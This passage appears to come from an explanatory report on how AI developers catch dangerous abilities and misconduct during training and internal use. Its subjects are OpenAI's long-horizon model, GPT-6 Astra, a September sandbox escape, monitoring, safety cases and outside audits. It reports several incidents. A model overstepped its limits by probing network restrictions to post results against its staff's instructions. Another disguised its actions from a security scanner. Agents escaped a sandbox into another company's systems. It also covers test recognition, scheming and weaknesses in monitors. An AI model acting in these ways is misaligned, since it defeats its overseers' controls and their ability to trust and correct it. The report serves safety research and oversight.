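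Anthropic published the results on 7 April, 42 days after staff began using the model widely. It did not release the model to the public, largely because the model was skilled at breaking into software, but offered it to selected organisations for defensive work.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had announced in May 2026 that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when some staff used the model, it did things that none of the company's tests before internal use had captured, and OpenAI suspended access.

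In one case, staff told the model to report its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a public post. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its network restrictions, found one, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same restrictions. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and, when a security scanner blocked it, disguised what it was doing.

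OpenAI treats these as failures of behaviour, but they also revealed an ability. A model with a 5% chance of finding a weakness in each five-minute attempt will nearly always fail if it stops after one, but will succeed 46% of the time if it keeps trying for an hour. Persistence alone could therefore have made the model more capable, without any improvement in its single attempts, and a short test would have missed the change.

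Many of OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, but this model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable and together led to something its users would never have approved. OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged the cases they missed to be low in severity.

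That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI gives no numbers and a model doesn't always repeat its mistakes when someone replays a situation. The company restored limited access several weeks before it published the account, and reports no serious evasion of safeguards since then. It doesn't say when the first incident happened or how long staff took to notice it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made its discovery about Astra by testing the model's abilities during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says that results from the previous few days and expert assessments had led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical ability. A later post dates the decision to 7 August. OpenAI had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

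The evidence became stronger over the following weeks. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on the new version, and while working on it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate sessions led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was at the Critical level.

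OpenAI's response in August also followed from another incident. In July, agents running one of its security evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI described the measures it took after the two events:

- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured the computer systems they trained on.
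- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.
- It paused work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

Some Astra training continued under the new rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the safeguards its framework required. It is hard to say how much of the delay the new ability caused, because OpenAI began the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident and cites both the ability and the incident as reasons for slowing down.

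The decision came quickly, a few days after the test results, but that doesn't show how long Astra had already had these abilities. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't state which checkpoint the company tested, when it had last tested an earlier one, or what prompted the tests. If a checkpoint from a month earlier would have done equally well, the company learned of the abilities a month late.

### The incident in September

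OpenAI had expanded its monitoring by September, when a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), dates what appears to be the same incident to 20 September and reports that OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI also said it would pause all other training and evaluation in which its most capable models used tools. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* included a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

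This is the only one of the four cases with a published detection time in minutes. The system detected a forbidden action soon after it happened, but didn't measure how long the model had been capable of finding such an opening. The weakness came partly from OpenAI's mistake in setting up the network.

### Watching a run as it happens

In the new monitoring, small classifiers check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble at every token it produces. If they find any, more expensive AI systems examine the model's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

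In addition to its rule for Astra, OpenAI began applying this monitoring in August to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on frontier reinforcement learning and internal use, but the Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation. Business Today reported that when OpenAI replayed the incident's records through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. But the engineers already knew about this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a different kind of attack.

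The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. In Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, generating attempts took 43.8% of the budget, so monitoring every attempt in a run with the same breakdown would add about 9% to the total. A large company can afford this, though the cost varies considerably between workloads.

OpenAI's monitoring system covers models that are taking actions, but during pretraining a model only predicts text. A model could therefore gain much of the knowledge it needs for a break-in without doing anything the monitor could flag.

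By November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external use of its frontier models. It had also decided to train them without live internet access, because it considered neither alignment nor sandboxes reliable enough on their own. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, under the date 9 November.

### Tests before wider internal use

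The incidents with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-horizon model both happened after staff got access, so the companies added checks at that stage of access. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes alignment tests that Astra had to pass before more of OpenAI's staff could use it. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was writing to support new legislation, so he gives no detail about the tests.

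Anthropic plans to repeat its 24-hour review for future models. It wants to rehearse the tests on an earlier version of the model, so that faulty tests don't use up the day, and to run more of them in the tools that staff use. These changes address two of the weaknesses it identified, but a review of a few days can't reliably find a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions. To deal with such behaviour, the companies have to keep monitoring the model after staff get access and limit what it can reach.

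These reviews mostly test behaviour, although Anthropic's also covered a few abilities relevant to escaping supervision. The early version of Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor detecting it. It could also do more reasoning without writing anything down, which makes a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do. The reviewers found these abilities because they had prepared tests for them.

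### A written case for continuing a run

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed going further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI would apply the idea before deployment, while a model is still being trained.

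The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they stop the run. They should hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders, since a model graded on its reasoning could learn to write whatever scores well. They should also keep records that nobody can alter afterwards.

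OpenAI suggests using checkpoints from a training run to attack the sandboxes and networks that contain the run, which would produce evidence about an ability while training is still under way. If a later checkpoint escapes where an earlier one failed against the same defences, the developer knows roughly when the model became able to do so. The result covers only escape from that particular system, but developers urgently need to know about this ability.

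OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings new complications. An engineer can calculate the load on a wing before an aircraft flies, but a developer arguing that the next month of training will be safe has to predict what the model will be able to do by the end of it, and forecasting methods are weakest at this. OpenAI could deal with this by asking for a new argument after a fixed amount of training, so that each one had to hold only for a short time.

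By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or the use of a model by staff or customers.

### Letting outsiders examine a run

A developer that writes its own safety case has a stake in the result. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, published on 5 July 2026, proposes that independent evaluators examine how a model developed during post-training. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is worried about scheming, where a model pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developers.

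Apollo argues that scheming may be easier to see halfway through post-training than at the end. A model might openly discuss deceiving its graders for a while and then stop, either because it has become honest or because it has learned not to write such things down. Someone who tests only the final model can't tell which. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming would be visible during training, and accepts that it might be undetectable throughout, but thinks the possibility is enough to justify looking.

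It describes three kinds of assessment, according to what the outsiders examine:

| Assessment | What evaluators see | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Answers and full reasoning from saved versions of the model | Competitors could use large amounts of this reasoning to train their own models |
| Data inspection | Worked examples, training tasks and the model's attempts at them | It can reveal secret methods that take only a sentence to pass on |
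| Process review | A record of problems that staff noticed and how they changed the training in response | Nobody knows how much correction is too much |

Checkpoint evaluations would be the easiest to start. An evaluator could send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run on its own computers, and Apollo Research wants companies to try this immediately. Direct access to the checkpoints would be better, because the evaluator could follow up on a strange answer. Apollo suggests starting data inspections with an old run, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently, to reduce the risk of leaks.

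Process reviews expose less than data inspections, and they address a problem that the other checks could miss. Suppose that whenever staff notice the model writing about cheating, they add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them, the developer may have trained the model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

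Companies also have little reason to open their training runs to evaluators until the evaluators have established methods, but evaluators can't develop those methods without access. Nobody has yet found a real scheming model to test the methods on. Cost and delay are smaller obstacles, because evaluators can examine saved checkpoints while the run continues.

### Which checks would reveal a new ability?

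Astra shows why a developer can't rely on checks of behaviour to reveal a new ability. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard security tasks in a simulated environment with tempting ways to cheat. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra was much better than Sol at breaking into software, so a monitor looking for misconduct in these tests would have flagged the less capable model.

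Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the tests. In about 29% of test transcripts, Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview's internal activity found signs that the model was considering whether someone was testing it. In either case, the lack of misconduct is no evidence of what Astra could do if a user asked, or if someone stole its parameters and removed its safeguards.

| Check | Could it reveal a new ability? | Could it reveal bad behaviour? |
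|---|---|---|
| Monitoring during training | Only if the model uses the ability in a way that triggers an alert | Yes, often within minutes |
| Review before internal use | Only abilities that the reviewers chose to test | Yes, if it is common enough |
| Safety case for reinforcement learning | Yes, for escape, if checkpoints attack the sandbox | Yes, through the monitoring it requires |
| Outside checkpoint evaluation | Yes, if the evaluator adds tests of ability | Yes, which is Apollo's purpose |
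| Outside data inspection or process review | Only indirectly | Yes, including its likely cause |

Monitoring could do more than companies have described. The automated systems that read training transcripts for misconduct could also look for surprising success, such as a model solving a kind of problem that no earlier checkpoint had solved. Training tasks are already scored, so this would help most with skills a model picks up while learning to do something else. It would still miss any skill the training tasks never call for.

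### When in the run did the ability appear?

None of the published accounts of these four cases gives the point in training at which an ability appeared. Anthropic tested several versions of Mythos Preview and considered trends during training. But for its automated tests of chemical and biological risk, it published only the highest score across versions, so readers can't tell whether the first version already did as well as the last.

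Records of this kind exist for open models such as Pythia and K2-Horizon, but those models were much less capable than Mythos Preview or Astra, and their abilities were far less dangerous.

The four cases therefore don't show that a dangerous ability can appear suddenly. Astra's skill at attacking software may have grown steadily for months before OpenAI ran the tests that revealed it, or most of it may have come in the final week before them. The public evidence fits both possibilities. To distinguish them, a company would have to run the same tests on a series of saved checkpoints, with the same prompts, tools and brief fine-tuning, and publish each score with the compute used up to that point. It could do this after the run, when the results would no longer reveal much to competitors.
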